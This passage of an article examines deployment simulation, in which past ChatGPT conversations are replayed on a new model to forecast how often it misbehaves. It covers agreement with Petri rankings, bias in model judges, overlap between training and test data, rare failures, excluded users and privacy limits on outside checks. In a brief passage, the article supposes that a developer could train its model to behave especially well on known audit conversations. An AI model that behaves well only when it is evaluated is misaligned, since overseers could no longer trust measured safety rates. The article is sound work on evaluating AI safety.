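The post also compares 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 Thinking judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, it compares the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations carry information about how models behave when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall score depends largely on everyday failings such as overconfidence. They also warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed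 the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

WildChat would be less reliable as a standard audit dataset. Many developers train on it, and one that knew auditors would use it could train its model to behave especially well in those conversations. Neither the paper nor the post tests for this. The close match with real rates suggests it wasn't a large problem for the OpenAI models studied, but is little evidence about other companies' models.

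### When the same conversations may also be training data

The study's ChatGPT conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. That permission can also cover training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists user-provided information among the model's training data, as does the card for GPT-5.6. The new model might therefore have trained on some of the conversations that OpenAI later uses to test it.

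Williams and colleagues don't discuss this possibility or describe any step to keep the sampled conversations out of training. The possible overlap is inferred from OpenAI's descriptions of its data, and there is no direct evidence of it.

An overlap would matter less here than in a test of ability, because there is no answer to memorise. But if OpenAI had used the Lisbon conversation to train GPT-5.4 not to invent hotel prices, the model would probably handle that conversation better than a new one, and the forecast would be too low. The same could happen if OpenAI found a problem in a simulation, trained the model on the flagged conversations and then reran the simulation on the same sample. OpenAI has used simulations to decide how to correct problems during development, though it hasn't described training on flagged conversations in this way.

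Overlap with the training data can't be the main reason for the study's largest errors. The second simulation of GPT-5.4 used conversations from after the model's release, which it can't have trained on. If overlap had made GPT-5.4 behave much better on the older prefixes, the two simulations' results would have differed widely, but the largest difference was a factor of about 2.5. A smaller effect could still exist, possibly hidden by changes in what people asked.

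Training on *similar* conversations doesn't make a forecast wrong, although Arena's critics worry that a model trained on Arena's prompts will do well only there. A model that has learned to behave well in typical ChatGPT conversations will also behave well when ChatGPT's users talk to it, so a low predicted rate of bad behavior would be correct. The forecast would be misleading only if it were used to predict behavior in another product or to make a comparison with a company that had no such data.

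The simplest protection would be to sample only conversations that took place after the new model's training data ends. This would also make the prefixes more recent, which the researchers recommend for other reasons. If that leaves too little time before a release, OpenAI could set aside all conversations from some users and never train on them. This would work better than setting aside single conversations, because people often ask the same thing twice.

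### Rare failures and missing users

Deployment simulation can't find failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of including a case. A product with a billion conversations would produce about a hundred cases. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate to account for this, but conventional stress tests are still necessary for the worst failures.

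The study also excludes people who don't share their data, temporary chats, business accounts, software that uses OpenAI's API and any conversation with an attached file. People may well keep their most sensitive questions for these settings, so the rates could differ there.

OpenAI automatically removes names and other identifying details before using a conversation, and publishes only overall rates. These steps protect users, but removing details can distort the results. In its tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that the removals were causing the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none.

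Privacy also prevents outsiders from checking how accurate the forecasts were. OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, so anyone can see what it predicted and when. But OpenAI also measured the real rates, using its own traffic and its own model as the grader. As with CursorBench, an outside auditor could check a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with that model's real rates. It instead checked the new simulation by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, and found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This check measures how realistic the environment is, but it doesn't test a forecast because it leaves out the effect of older prefixes. OpenAI plans to prioritise comparing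 forecasts with real rates in future system cards.
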